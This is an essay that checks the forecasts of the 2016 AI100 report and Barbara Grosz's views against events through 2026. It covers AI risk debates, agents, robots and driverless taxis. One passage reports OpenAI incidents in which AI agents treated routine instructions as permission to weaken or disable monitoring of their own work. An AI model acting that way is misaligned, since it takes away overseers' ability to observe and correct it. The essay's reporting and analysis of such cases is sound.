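# Barbara Grosz and the 2016 AI100 report: its outlook for 2030 checked against events

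## What did Barbara Grosz and the AI100 study set out to do in 2016?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project in which a new group of experts reviews the state of AI and its effects on people about every five years. Its founders intend it to run for at least a century. The first review, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016 and described how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, led the seventeen people who wrote it. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist who had studied since the 1970s how people and machines might talk and work together, chaired the committee that commissioned it. Later panels published reviews in 2021 and November 2026. By December 2026, about ten years of the forecast period had passed,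 long enough to check many of the forecasts.

### From Asilomar to Stanford

AI100 was a follow-up to a panel on the long-term future of AI that Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up in 2008 while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). One group on the panel studied popular hopes and fears about runaway machines, another studied nearer problems such as privacy and criminal use, and a third studied ethics and law. The groups met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

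The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers found their own field's progress somewhat disappointing. Most of the panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The first group wanted scientists to tell the public so, and to turn attention to shorter-term challenges. It also wanted more research on checking how complex systems behave.

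Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the 2009 Asilomar panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. That would be 2014, the year Horvitz took his plan for a longer study to Stanford. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, nine of whom went on to serve on AI100's first committee or its first panel, including Grosz and Stone. Several people who wrote the 2016 report had therefore already taken part in an exercise whose participants wanted to calm the public, though this doesn't prove that they still held the 2009 view.

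Horvitz thought one study was too short for the questions it had raised. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) reasoned that a university would be the most stable host for a programme that had to outlive its founders, and that each new panel could draw on earlier panels' archive. He listed eighteen topics, running from privacy and warfare to machine consciousness. They included the loss of control of AI systems, what researchers might do in advance to make it less likely, and how well people had predicted advances in AI before. He expected the slow adoption of useful AI in hospitals, in schools and on roads to go on doing more harm than the things people worried about.

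### Who chose the question and who answered it

Horvitz's memo divided the work between two bodies. A Standing Committee with rotating members runs the project, recruits each report's authors and may set their terms of reference. A Study Panel then spends about a year making the assessments and writing them up.

Grosz was the first chair of the Standing Committee, which had six other members, including Horvitz. The committee had expected to have several years to prepare. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) explains that within a few months AI was entering daily life too fast for that, so the committee shortened the schedule. In the summer of 2015 it wrote the charge and recruited Stone, and together they picked the rest of the panel. The charge was to identify the advances that might come over fifteen years and their effects on city life,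 the engineering, policy and legal work those advances would need, and ways to steer the results toward the good of society. The panel brainstormed online, spent a full day writing at a conference in February 2016, revised the drafts, and met again in July to choose the main messages, which appear in the margins of the finished report.

Grosz helped choose the question for the 2016 report, but seventeen other people wrote its predictions. The panel thanked her for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", and her curriculum vitae shows close ties to some of its members: Ece Kamar had been her doctoral student, Sarit Kraus had been her co-author since the early 1990s, and Julia Hirschberg was another co-author from those years. Nobody outside those meetings can tell which sentences Grosz would have written differently.

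The best evidence of what Grosz endorsed is the 2018 column she and Stone wrote for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. In some places, such as on self-driving vehicles, they relay what the panel projected. In others they speak for themselves, as when they call a general-purpose AI "science fiction", and it is fair to hold her to those statements. She gave her views without Stone in interviews, the longest of which is a chapter in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018).

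Grosz bears less responsibility for the later reports. By her own record, she chaired the committee until 2018 and left it in 2019. However, *The present and future of AI* (2021), an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), still described her as a member when the second report came out.

### A typical North American city

The Standing Committee considered a survey of AI's subfields, a study of one technology such as machine learning, and a study of one area of use such as healthcare. It chose life in 2030 because the uses of AI would affect one another, and cities because most people live in them and many of the technologies would be used together there. Cities around the world differ too much for a panel to cover in one year, so the committee limited the study to North American cities.

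Within its focus on cities, the panel chose eight domains: transport, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, and entertainment. For each one it looked back to 2000 and forward to 2030. The focus on cities excluded military uses, though the committee said in the preface that it did not mean to play down their importance. This is a large omission, including by Grosz's own standards, since she told Ford that weapons were the one area where she saw "extraordinary danger".

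A member of the panel described the method in the Computing Research Association's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Each author covered the years 2000 to 2030 in an area they already knew. The member was surprised by how few new and disruptive ideas appear in thirty years, and by how hard it is to guess which old ones will combine. Deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), cloud computing and the mass of data on the Web had each developed separately before their combination transformed computer vision and language understanding.

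That account points to a weakness in the design. An expert on transport or schools is well placed to extend a trend within that field, but not to foresee a single method that affects all eight domains. The committee had seen the problem, since the charge told the panel to attend to links between subfields. It is unclear whether a panel working domain by domain could do much about it.

In all its predictions, the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it thought excessively optimistic or pessimistic. Grosz and Stone wrote that the aim was a "balanced and sober" assessment by people at the centre of the field. This is sensible protection against hype, but it also means the report would miss an extreme view that turned out to be right, and the column gives no test for what counted as excessive. Grosz and Stone did concede, as some readers had pointed out, that the panel was less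 varied in geography and discipline than they wanted, which they attributed to the rushed schedule.

The report was intended for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers. In the summary, the panel reassured the public that AI was no imminent threat to humankind. In the preface, the Standing Committee hoped that the report would be useful "for both its failures and successes" in predicting where AI would go. Grosz is listed first under that statement, which invited readers to check the forecasts against events.

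### Talk, teamwork and the case for complementing people

Grosz came to AI through language. She studied mathematics at Cornell, joined the AI centre of SRI International, a research institute in California, in 1973, took her doctorate at Berkeley in 1977 and moved to Harvard in 1986. Her early work drew on real conversations between people doing a task. Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* describes a recording in which one person explains to another by teletype how to put together an air compressor. One of them writes "it" for an object that neither has mentioned for half an hour, and both know what "it" refers to. To work out the reference, a computer needs some model of what the speakers are trying to do and how far they have got, as well as rules of grammar.

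In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us*, Grosz dates her first paper on such a model to 1975. Later, she and Candace Sidner tried to describe dialogue with the planning methods that AI researchers had built for single robots, and found that the methods didn't work. She explained why to Ford with the example of two children, one with blue blocks and one with red, who build a tower of both colours. The children have a plan together that can't be produced by adding two individual plans. The first child does not have a private plan for the blue blocks with gaps that happen to fit the other child's red ones.

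With Kraus, she turned this into a formal model of collaboration. In the model, people split a task, assign the parts, commit to doing them, and leave the details of each part to whoever took it on. The model must also specify who can do what, what happens when a part fails, and what a member who fails owes the others. One tenet is that no member should take on a task without the knowledge or ability to do it.

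Much of what Grosz says about present-day AI applies that tenet to products. Her stock example is the customer-service chatbot that cannot understand what the customer wants. She would have had a person deal with the customer and a computer help that person answer faster. Her larger worry, she told Harvard Magazine, was "dumb systems that people think are smart". To try out her own theory, she chose the care of children with complex medical conditions, who may each see 12 or 15 doctors. She and Lee Sanders, a Stanford paediatrician, worked on software that left treatment to the doctors but helped them share information and coordinate their work.

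She also proposed a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Her version requires a system to work so well on a team, over a long period, that its human teammates never have to wonder why it made a mistake no person would make. She thought this was a better goal because researchers can work toward it gradually, starting with a small area of work, while the Turing test can only be passed or failed.

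This leads to her best-known position, that AI should complement people and not replace them. Grosz gave two reasons in *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*. The first is that people already produce human intelligence by having children, and that intelligence has limits, so copying it is an odd goal. The second is that machines will have to operate among people unless engineers send them to Mars. A fully self-driving car still meets pedestrians and cyclists, and a partly self-driving one has to hand control back to a driver whose attention is limited.

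Most of this is advice about what to build, which can be good even if nobody follows it, but it depends on a factual premise. Grosz told Ford that people and computers would have complementary abilities "for the foreseeable future". If machines came to do nearly everything that people do, the argument from complementary skills would be much weaker, though the point about living among people would still hold. She also expected slow progress in her own speciality. According to Harvard Magazine's *Language as a litmus test for AI*, a companion piece to the 2019 feature, systems that could take part in everyday human dialogue were "probably decades hence".

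### Ethics at the design stage

At the 2016 launch, Stone talked about the economy, jobs and incomes, while Grosz talked about design. Harvard SEAS's *Artificial Intelligence in 2030* quotes her as arguing that taking the ethical and policy problems seriously right away would lead to better systems and more fitting policies to govern them. She hoped the report would start "a century-long conversation" about how to shape the technology.

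Two years later she explained her view more fully to Ford. She said engineers should ask which systems they ought to build as well as which ones they can, and every design team should include people trained to think about unintended consequences. Tesla, she said, could have called its system driver assistance but chose to call it Autopilot. She thought that whether AI led to a disaster would depend on such choices. She also wanted regulation, but only to deal with problems that good design could not solve. She opposed halting research over distant existential threats and considered the interest in human-level AI a distraction from existing ethical problems.

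Ford objected that businesses make money by cutting costs, and that replacing workers cuts costs. Grosz agreed entirely, but she answered that companies could compete on working well with people, as Volvo had competed on safety, and that universities could train engineers to think about more than efficiency. The Volvo example shows that companies can compete on something other than cost, but not that they often do. Engineers with good judgement may also still have to work within a manager's budget.

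She did set up the training part. In 2015 she started a Harvard course on the design and ethics of intelligent systems, and the following year more than 140 students applied for its 25 places. In one exercise, which is reproduced on her slides in *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz 2023), students join the "money team" of a social media company with a new client in the fitness business. They have to list the features of a user's profile that the company's algorithm should use to decide who sees the advertisement. The instructions don't mention ethics, so the students have to notice for themselves that they are deciding what to do with other people's personal data.

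Demand for the course persuaded Grosz that ethics belonged in the rest of the curriculum too. Her colleagues were willing to teach it but had no training in the subject, so she and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded a programme called Embedded EthiCS. It pairs the lecturer of an existing computer science course with a philosopher, at first a graduate student and later usually a postdoctoral fellow. According to the Harvard Gazette, the two look through the course material for a topic that naturally raises an ethical question. The philosopher then prepares and teaches a module on it, which might cover fairness in a machine learning class or censorship in a class on social networks. The philosophers and computer scientists also meet every week to work on the modules. Grosz thought codes of professional conduct were not enough, and wanted students to weigh consequences against duties and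 to think about justice and whom a system serves.

The programme grew from four courses in the spring of 2017 to 47 different courses by the spring of 2023, with 125 modules taught and some 9,500 students. There is much less evidence of its effect. Harvard Magazine reported surveys in which 80 to 90 percent of students approved of the teaching and wanted more of it, but these measure only popularity. Grosz told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that enough students thinking this way would change how technology companies design things. That claim matters more, and a survey at the end of a course cannot test it. In 2023 her slides still listed methods of assessment as something to develop.

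She also brought this argument to national policy. In 2022 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, a report by a committee that Grosz chaired. The report covers the ethics and governance of computing research and its applications, so it places responsibility on researchers, a step before the product team. In her 2023 talk, Grosz cited it as a guide to combining computer science with philosophy and the social sciences.

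Grosz has said very little in public about generative AI, and statements from 2023 to 2026 are hard to find. In the 2023 slides, under the heading of an "unmet challenge" for dialogue systems, she reproduced a 2015 conversation in which a machine keeps urging someone to praise a sister who has just wrecked her project. Below it she added one line: "And now there's ChatGPT and its siblings." This reads as a worry that the old problem had grown, but it is too short to count as a revised forecast. Any judgement of her outlook must therefore rest mainly on what she said between 2016 and 2019.

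### How to grade the forecasts

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play his imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Grosz (2012) quotes the passage in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today*. Anyone can check the prediction because it includes a date, a measure and a threshold.

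The 2016 panel seldom wrote this way. In a typical sentence, it said that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace", without giving a year for "soon" or a number for "commonplace". A fair reading requires setting some conventions before looking at the results.

Where the panel gave no probability, "will" counts as a firm forecast and "likely" means more probable than not. A "likely" forecast that fails still counts as a miss, although one failure does not refute it. "Could" and "may" commit the panel to almost nothing. Forecasts without a date are due by 2030, the end of the panel's chosen period, except those worded as "soon", "near term" or "near future". Those are due by December 2026, since ten years is already a generous allowance for "soon". Where the panel gave no threshold, its words take their ordinary meaning in the typical North American city it chose as its subject,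 so something that exists in only a few districts of a few cities does not count as commonplace.

The five grades are then as follows.

- Borne out: the thing has happened, or the stated condition has held for as long as the forecast required.
- Partly borne out: one part came true and another did not, or the direction was right and the size or speed clearly wrong.
- Not borne out: the deadline has passed without the thing happening, or events have already contradicted the forecast. A forecast that something will not happen fails on the day it does.
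- Open until 2030: the deadline has not come, and the evidence so far could still go either way.
- Too vague to grade: two careful people with the same facts could reach opposite verdicts. The panel's remark that AI "could profoundly transform society for the better in the coming decades" belongs here.

The same grades apply to Grosz's statements about what machines can or will do, but not to her views on what people ought to build, because those are not forecasts.

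## Was the panel right that AI was no imminent threat and would stay specialised?

The 2016 panel's reassurance about AI fills only a few sentences of its report but contains five claims. Some describe the technology as it stood in 2016, which deserves little credit as forecasting, so the grades below apply to what each claim implied about later years.

| Claim | What the panel said of 2016 | What it implied about the future | Grade |
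|---|---|---|---|
| AI is no imminent threat | There was no cause for concern | Near-term systems are unlikely to choose to harm people | Borne out |
| Machines lack self-sustaining long-term goals | Nobody had built such a machine | Nobody is likely to build one in the near future | Borne out, on the public evidence |
| Superhuman robots are not coming | None was on the horizon | They are probably not even possible | Too vague to grade |
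| AI systems are specialised | Each application took years of research and its own construction | Growth will come from similar systems | Not borne out |
| Fear of AI does harm | (no claim) | If society is mainly fearful, missteps will slow AI or drive it underground, and safety work will suffer | Too vague to grade |

The claim about specialised systems is the hardest to grade because it described AI in the present tense. The description was fair at the time. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that had just beaten a human Go champion, could only play Go. But the panel also expected AI to spread through "similarly targeted applications", and its forecasts for roads, clinics and homes mostly assume that engineers build each system for a specific job, so the grade is for that assumption.

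### The quarrel over "imminent"

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and sat on the panel, also argued against the alarm under his own name. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that the popular dystopian picture is wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". A machine might be very good at solving problems and still do only what people ask.

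In September 2016, less than three weeks after the report came out, Etzioni published a survey in MIT Technology Review to challenge the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread worry about AI. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a single question, asking when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

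Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine on 2 November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, then found his answer used as evidence that he saw no threat, because Etzioni counted anything past 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger directly. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

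They mainly argued that a risk can deserve work now without being imminent. The danger they described comes from running an optimiser more intelligent than the people who wrote its objectives, because nobody can predict what it will do or be sure of undoing it. The machine need not be malicious or conscious. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960, and it was still unsolved. They thought ignoring the danger because it was decades away made no more sense than ignoring climate change for the same reason. They also noted that Lord Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

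This combination of views was not unusual. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had reported that top-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people at most professions within the century, but thought the date very hard to predict.

In a short, partly conciliatory reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, repeated that claims about risk need data, and noted that both sides thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom. His case is better than it looks from that exchange. None of the 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and it did not arrive in that time, so anyone who took the headlines to mean that a takeover was near had been misled.

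Delaying AI could also do harm. Etzioni told Inverse that he believed preventable medical error was the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals, and that he hoped AI would end such mistakes. Dafoe and Russell answered such arguments by saying that an engineer who studies meltdowns isn't forgetting about cheap electricity. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much effort to devote to the risks of a machine that nobody in 2016 could describe, since some early safety work was bound to prepare for the wrong kind of system.

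Neither survey is much use for predicting when strong AI will arrive. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that in another survey of AI researchers, several respondents were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20 percent chance or less by 2100.

The grade should reflect that the two sides barely differed about the near term. Ten years without a catastrophe support the panel's finding, but Dafoe and Russell had not predicted one by then either, so those years don't show who was right about starting early. A fairer complaint about the panel is that it went straight from "not imminent" to the benefits of AI. In his founding memo, Horvitz had asked what researchers might do in advance to prevent a loss of control, and the panel's summary gives the public no answer to that.

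### Driving and laundry

In their 2018 column, Grosz and Stone argued that AI would not easily carry over from one task to another. Driving a car and folding laundry make different demands on reasoning and, they wrote, need "very different algorithms and capabilities". People can do both, so they tend to assume that an AI that can help with driving should also be able to fold laundry. But engineers had built the AI applications of the day with methods specific to each domain, so success at driving was little evidence that AI could do laundry. Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI, which could be added to any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction".

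This argument includes advice not to infer from a machine's success at one task that it will manage another that people find similar. That advice has held up much better than the accompanying engineering claim that different tasks need different algorithms.

A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, and then to follow instructions. People can ask it in ordinary words for a translation, a contract summary or a computer program, without anyone having to build a new system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly survey that began as an offshoot of AI100, includes results for many such models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was tested on tasks including four that would each have been a separate research project in 2016. It scored about 85 percent on legal reasoning, 68 percent on reading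 mortgage tax documents, 66 percent on operating a desktop computer, and 70 percent on customer service for shops and airlines.

Grosz and Stone could reply that this breadth still takes targeted work. Developers have made their largest recent gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The 2016 panel deserves some credit for picking out this method as the one that promised to take AI from recognising patterns to taking actions. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But developers put all that training into one model, which can then do thousands of jobs that nobody prepared it for individually, without years of research and a unique construction for each application.

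Grosz and Stone's description of general-purpose AI as "science fiction" was defensible in 2018. They gave no date for when that would change, though they called generalised intelligence "much further from realization" than specialised AI. ChatGPT came out four years later. Read as a forecast, their statement, like the panel's, was not borne out. Present models still cannot improve every device, but they are already "general-purpose" in the ordinary sense that a single system can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt.

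The advice about evidence has held up because the abilities of these models are uneven in ways that human standards would not predict. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But on a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model was right 50 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for people.

Household robots are a stronger example. Stanford HAI's headline figure is that robots succeed in only 12 percent of "real household tasks", but "real" is misleading because the tasks were simulated. The figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, whose designers asked people which chores they wanted robots to do and turned the answers into 1,000 activities in virtual homes. In the 2025 competition, the best team completed 12.4 percent of the tasks and scored 26 percent when partial progress counted. On RLBench, an easier simulation with 18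 short jobs such as stacking objects, the best method succeeds 89 percent of the time. The competition results are about a year old, a long time in this field, and simulations may not show how well a robot would do in someone's kitchen. Still, these scores are far less impressive than the mathematics medal.

Laundry has turned out to be an unlucky example, because driving and laundry folding now share a type of algorithm, the vision-language-action model. In these models, a single network takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out motor commands, replacing the separate modules for seeing, planning and acting that engineers used to build. The company Physical Intelligence has trained models of this type that fold laundry on several different robots without retraining for the task, and the chip company Nvidia has made one for driving, called Alpamayo 1. However, no one model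 does both jobs well, and the laundry folders are still research systems.

The panel also expected researchers to return to some older forms of AI once they saw the "inevitable limitations" of pure deep learning. Whether they will remains open until 2030. Language models do use conventional software as a tool, but robotics has so far moved toward using one large network.

The panel's predictions about commercial robots have held up better so far, though they too run until 2030. It expected special-purpose machines to deliver packages and clean offices, while costs and unreliable hardware kept commercial uses narrow "for the foreseeable future". Figure AI's humanoid robot spent 11 months loading parts at a BMW plant, and the Norwegian company 1X has a waiting list for a $20,000 household robot, but Stanford HAI found pilot projects and promises more often than wide use. The panel also wrote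 that deep learning had barely begun to influence robotics because labelled data were so hard to collect, and HAI still considers data the biggest constraint.

Etzioni later disagreed with Grosz and Stone about what driving can reveal. A reader's notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni* list the warning signs he proposed for the approach of human-level general AI: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. One such test is to work out what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, much like the "it" in Grosz's air-compressor recordings. By 2026 the best models had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that includes such pronoun puzzles, and driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. By the standard of Etzioni, a leading sceptic, at least one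 warning sign had appeared and another had partly appeared.

### Long tasks and lasting goals

The panel's second reassurance was that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The test of this forecast is AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose each action themselves.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In January 2026 the best measured horizon on software tasks was about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a newer model had reached about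 12 hours by early March, though the confidence interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few very long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year and had given only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is around the 40 hours Cotra had thought unlikely, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

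AI models perform less well when a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models and considered none useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on real tasks from its own work and none met the standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

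These measurements all concern ability, but the panel was talking about goals. When an agent works on a week-long task, a user supplies the objective, and it lapses when the task ends, though the agent's persistence in working around obstacles can look like determination. A system with a self-sustaining goal would keep it from task to task without anyone asking it to. The forecast stands because no developer has announced such a system.

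The absence of machines with lasting goals of their own is less reassuring than it was in 2016, because agents have caused trouble without such goals. In October 2026 Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of misbehaviour. That month OpenAI also described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory. Even without a lasting purpose, a system trained hard to finish tasks may treat a monitor as an obstacle. This is a small version of the problem Dafoe and Russell described, in which a capable optimiser pursues an objective that its makers have not specified well enough.

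Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is still correct, but it protects nobody once companies sell autonomy as a product.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the AI industry, reject talk of rogue machines. In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, they argue that the year's hacking incidents were fundamentally security failures, and that the phrase "rogue model" shifts blame for a company's decisions onto its product. Grosz, who told Ford that disaster would depend on design choices, would probably agree with much of this. Their argument settles who is to blame, but a company that is fully responsible for an agent may still be unable to predict what it will do.

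The OpenAI cases are also limited evidence because the company chose what to publish, and a failure rate can't be calculated from 19 cases out of an unknown number of runs. None of the cases was a catastrophe or showed a machine that had set out to hurt people, so the panel's near-term forecast still holds.

### Superhuman robots and the cost of fear

The panel gave no argument for its view that a "race of superhuman robots" was probably not even possible, and its own definition of AI suggests otherwise. It placed the pocket calculator and the human brain on one spectrum, differing in scale, speed, autonomy and generality but not in kind. If that is right, it's hard to see what would stop engineers at the human level. The view was also a minority one among the fellows Etzioni surveyed, only a quarter of whom said that superintelligence would never come.

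Perhaps the panel only meant the robot armies of films. If so, the state of household robots supports the panel's claim for now, though a robot's failure to tidy a room in 2025 is no evidence about what is possible in principle. The claim is too vague to grade because its two readings lead to different verdicts.

The report's warning about fear applies only if society approaches AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", and the report gives no way to measure that. Companies have built and sold AI very quickly since 2016, so it would be hard to argue that fear was the main response.

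The panel also assumed that slowing AI would hold back work on safety. In 2026 many developers argued the reverse. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November METR published a heavily redacted study which suggested, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The study revived fears of the runaway self-improvement that most of the 2009 Asilomar panel had doubted.

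These calls show that alarm has spread to people at the centre of the field, whose sober judgement the 2016 report was meant to represent. They don't prove there is danger, and the people making them have interests of their own. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. No general slowdown had taken place by December 2026, so nobody yet knows whether one would help or hinder safety research.

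## How have the forecasts for transport, healthcare and jobs held up?

The panel's forecasts about transport, healthcare and jobs are easier to check than its reassurances about danger, because there are records of taxi rides, medical devices and payrolls. The panel did best on healthcare, where it was cautious, and worst on transport. It has been roughly right so far about the pace of change in jobs, but most of the workers it named were not the first to be affected.

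| Domain | What the panel forecast in 2016 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Autonomous transport will soon be commonplace | Partly borne out |
| Transport | Cars will become better drivers than people | Borne out, where driverless taxis run |
| Transport | City-dwellers will own fewer cars | Open until 2030 |
| Transport | City-dwellers will live further from work | Partly borne out, for another reason |
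| Transport | Traffic jams and parking problems will become obsolete | Not borne out |
| Transport | Vehicles of radically new form are unlikely to be widely adopted by 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Healthcare | Fully automated radiology will probably not arrive by 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Healthcare | AI that sorts or double-checks images will likely make imaging faster and more cost-effective | Partly borne out |
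| Healthcare | AI promises to change doctors' mental work, given enough data | Too vague to grade |
| Healthcare | Cheap sensors and better hearing aids will help older people at home | Borne out |
| Healthcare | Machines will give older people physical help | Open until 2030 |
| Jobs | AI will likely replace tasks, not jobs, in the near term | Partly borne out |
| Jobs | Change will likely be gradual | Open until 2030 |
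| Jobs | AI is poised to replace taxi and truck drivers | Not borne out |

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi service, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Joshua Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with the service in October and 15 more on the company's list. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026.

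Using more recent figures from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Its fleet size varies widely by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cited Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver.

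Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they run. The best independent evidence is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund. Companies have to report minor scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where its cars had driven few miles.

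Waymo reports a larger advantage from a larger sample. In 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than its human benchmark, and 82 percent fewer with any injury, by its own count. Waymo is assessing its own product, and the benchmark leaves out freeways. But it lists the crash reports it used so that others can repeat the work, and the insurers' researchers also found about four-fifths fewer injury crashes.

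Hubbard found that remote staff still assisted Waymo's cars about four times per 100 rides in California, and that Waymo kept the cars off the freeways for more than two months in 2026. The panel was right about the quality of the driving, which was what it had forecast.

### "Soon be commonplace", word by word

The panel's best-known transport forecast was that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". Depending on how readers interpret those words, the forecast has been borne out, partly borne out or not borne out.

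| Meaning given to the words | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that steer and brake while a driver supervises | Widely on sale | Borne out |
| Driverless cars in San Francisco | More than 1,200 taxis, open to the public | Borne out |
| Driverless cars in a typical North American city, by December 2026 | None in most cities, but fast growth | Partly borne out |
| Driverless cars in a typical North American city, by 2030 | Expansion under way | Open until 2030 |
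| Driverless cars as the way most people get around, by December 2026 | Under 1 percent of driving even in Waymo's main cities | Not borne out |

"Autonomous" should mean driverless here. The panel called Tesla's cars "semi-autonomous" and doubted that the approach could last, because drivers pay less attention as they come to trust the car. San Francisco, where the technology has gone furthest, is not a typical city. The United States has more than 300 cities with over 100,000 people, and Waymo serves 15.

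The last row rests on a rough calculation. IIHS put human driving in the four cities it studied at 222 billion miles over at most four years, or at least about 14 billion miles a quarter. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Even if all of those miles were in the four cities, Waymo's share of driving there would be below half of one percent.

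"Soon" is the hardest word in the forecast to grade. The panel cited, without endorsing it, a prediction that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020, so it may have had only a few years in mind. The forecast misses even the more generous deadline of December 2026, but anyone in 15 cities can summon a self-driving car by phone. The forecast was right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed, which makes it partly borne out. Someone stricter about deadlines would call it not borne out on the same facts.

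### Car ownership, commutes and traffic

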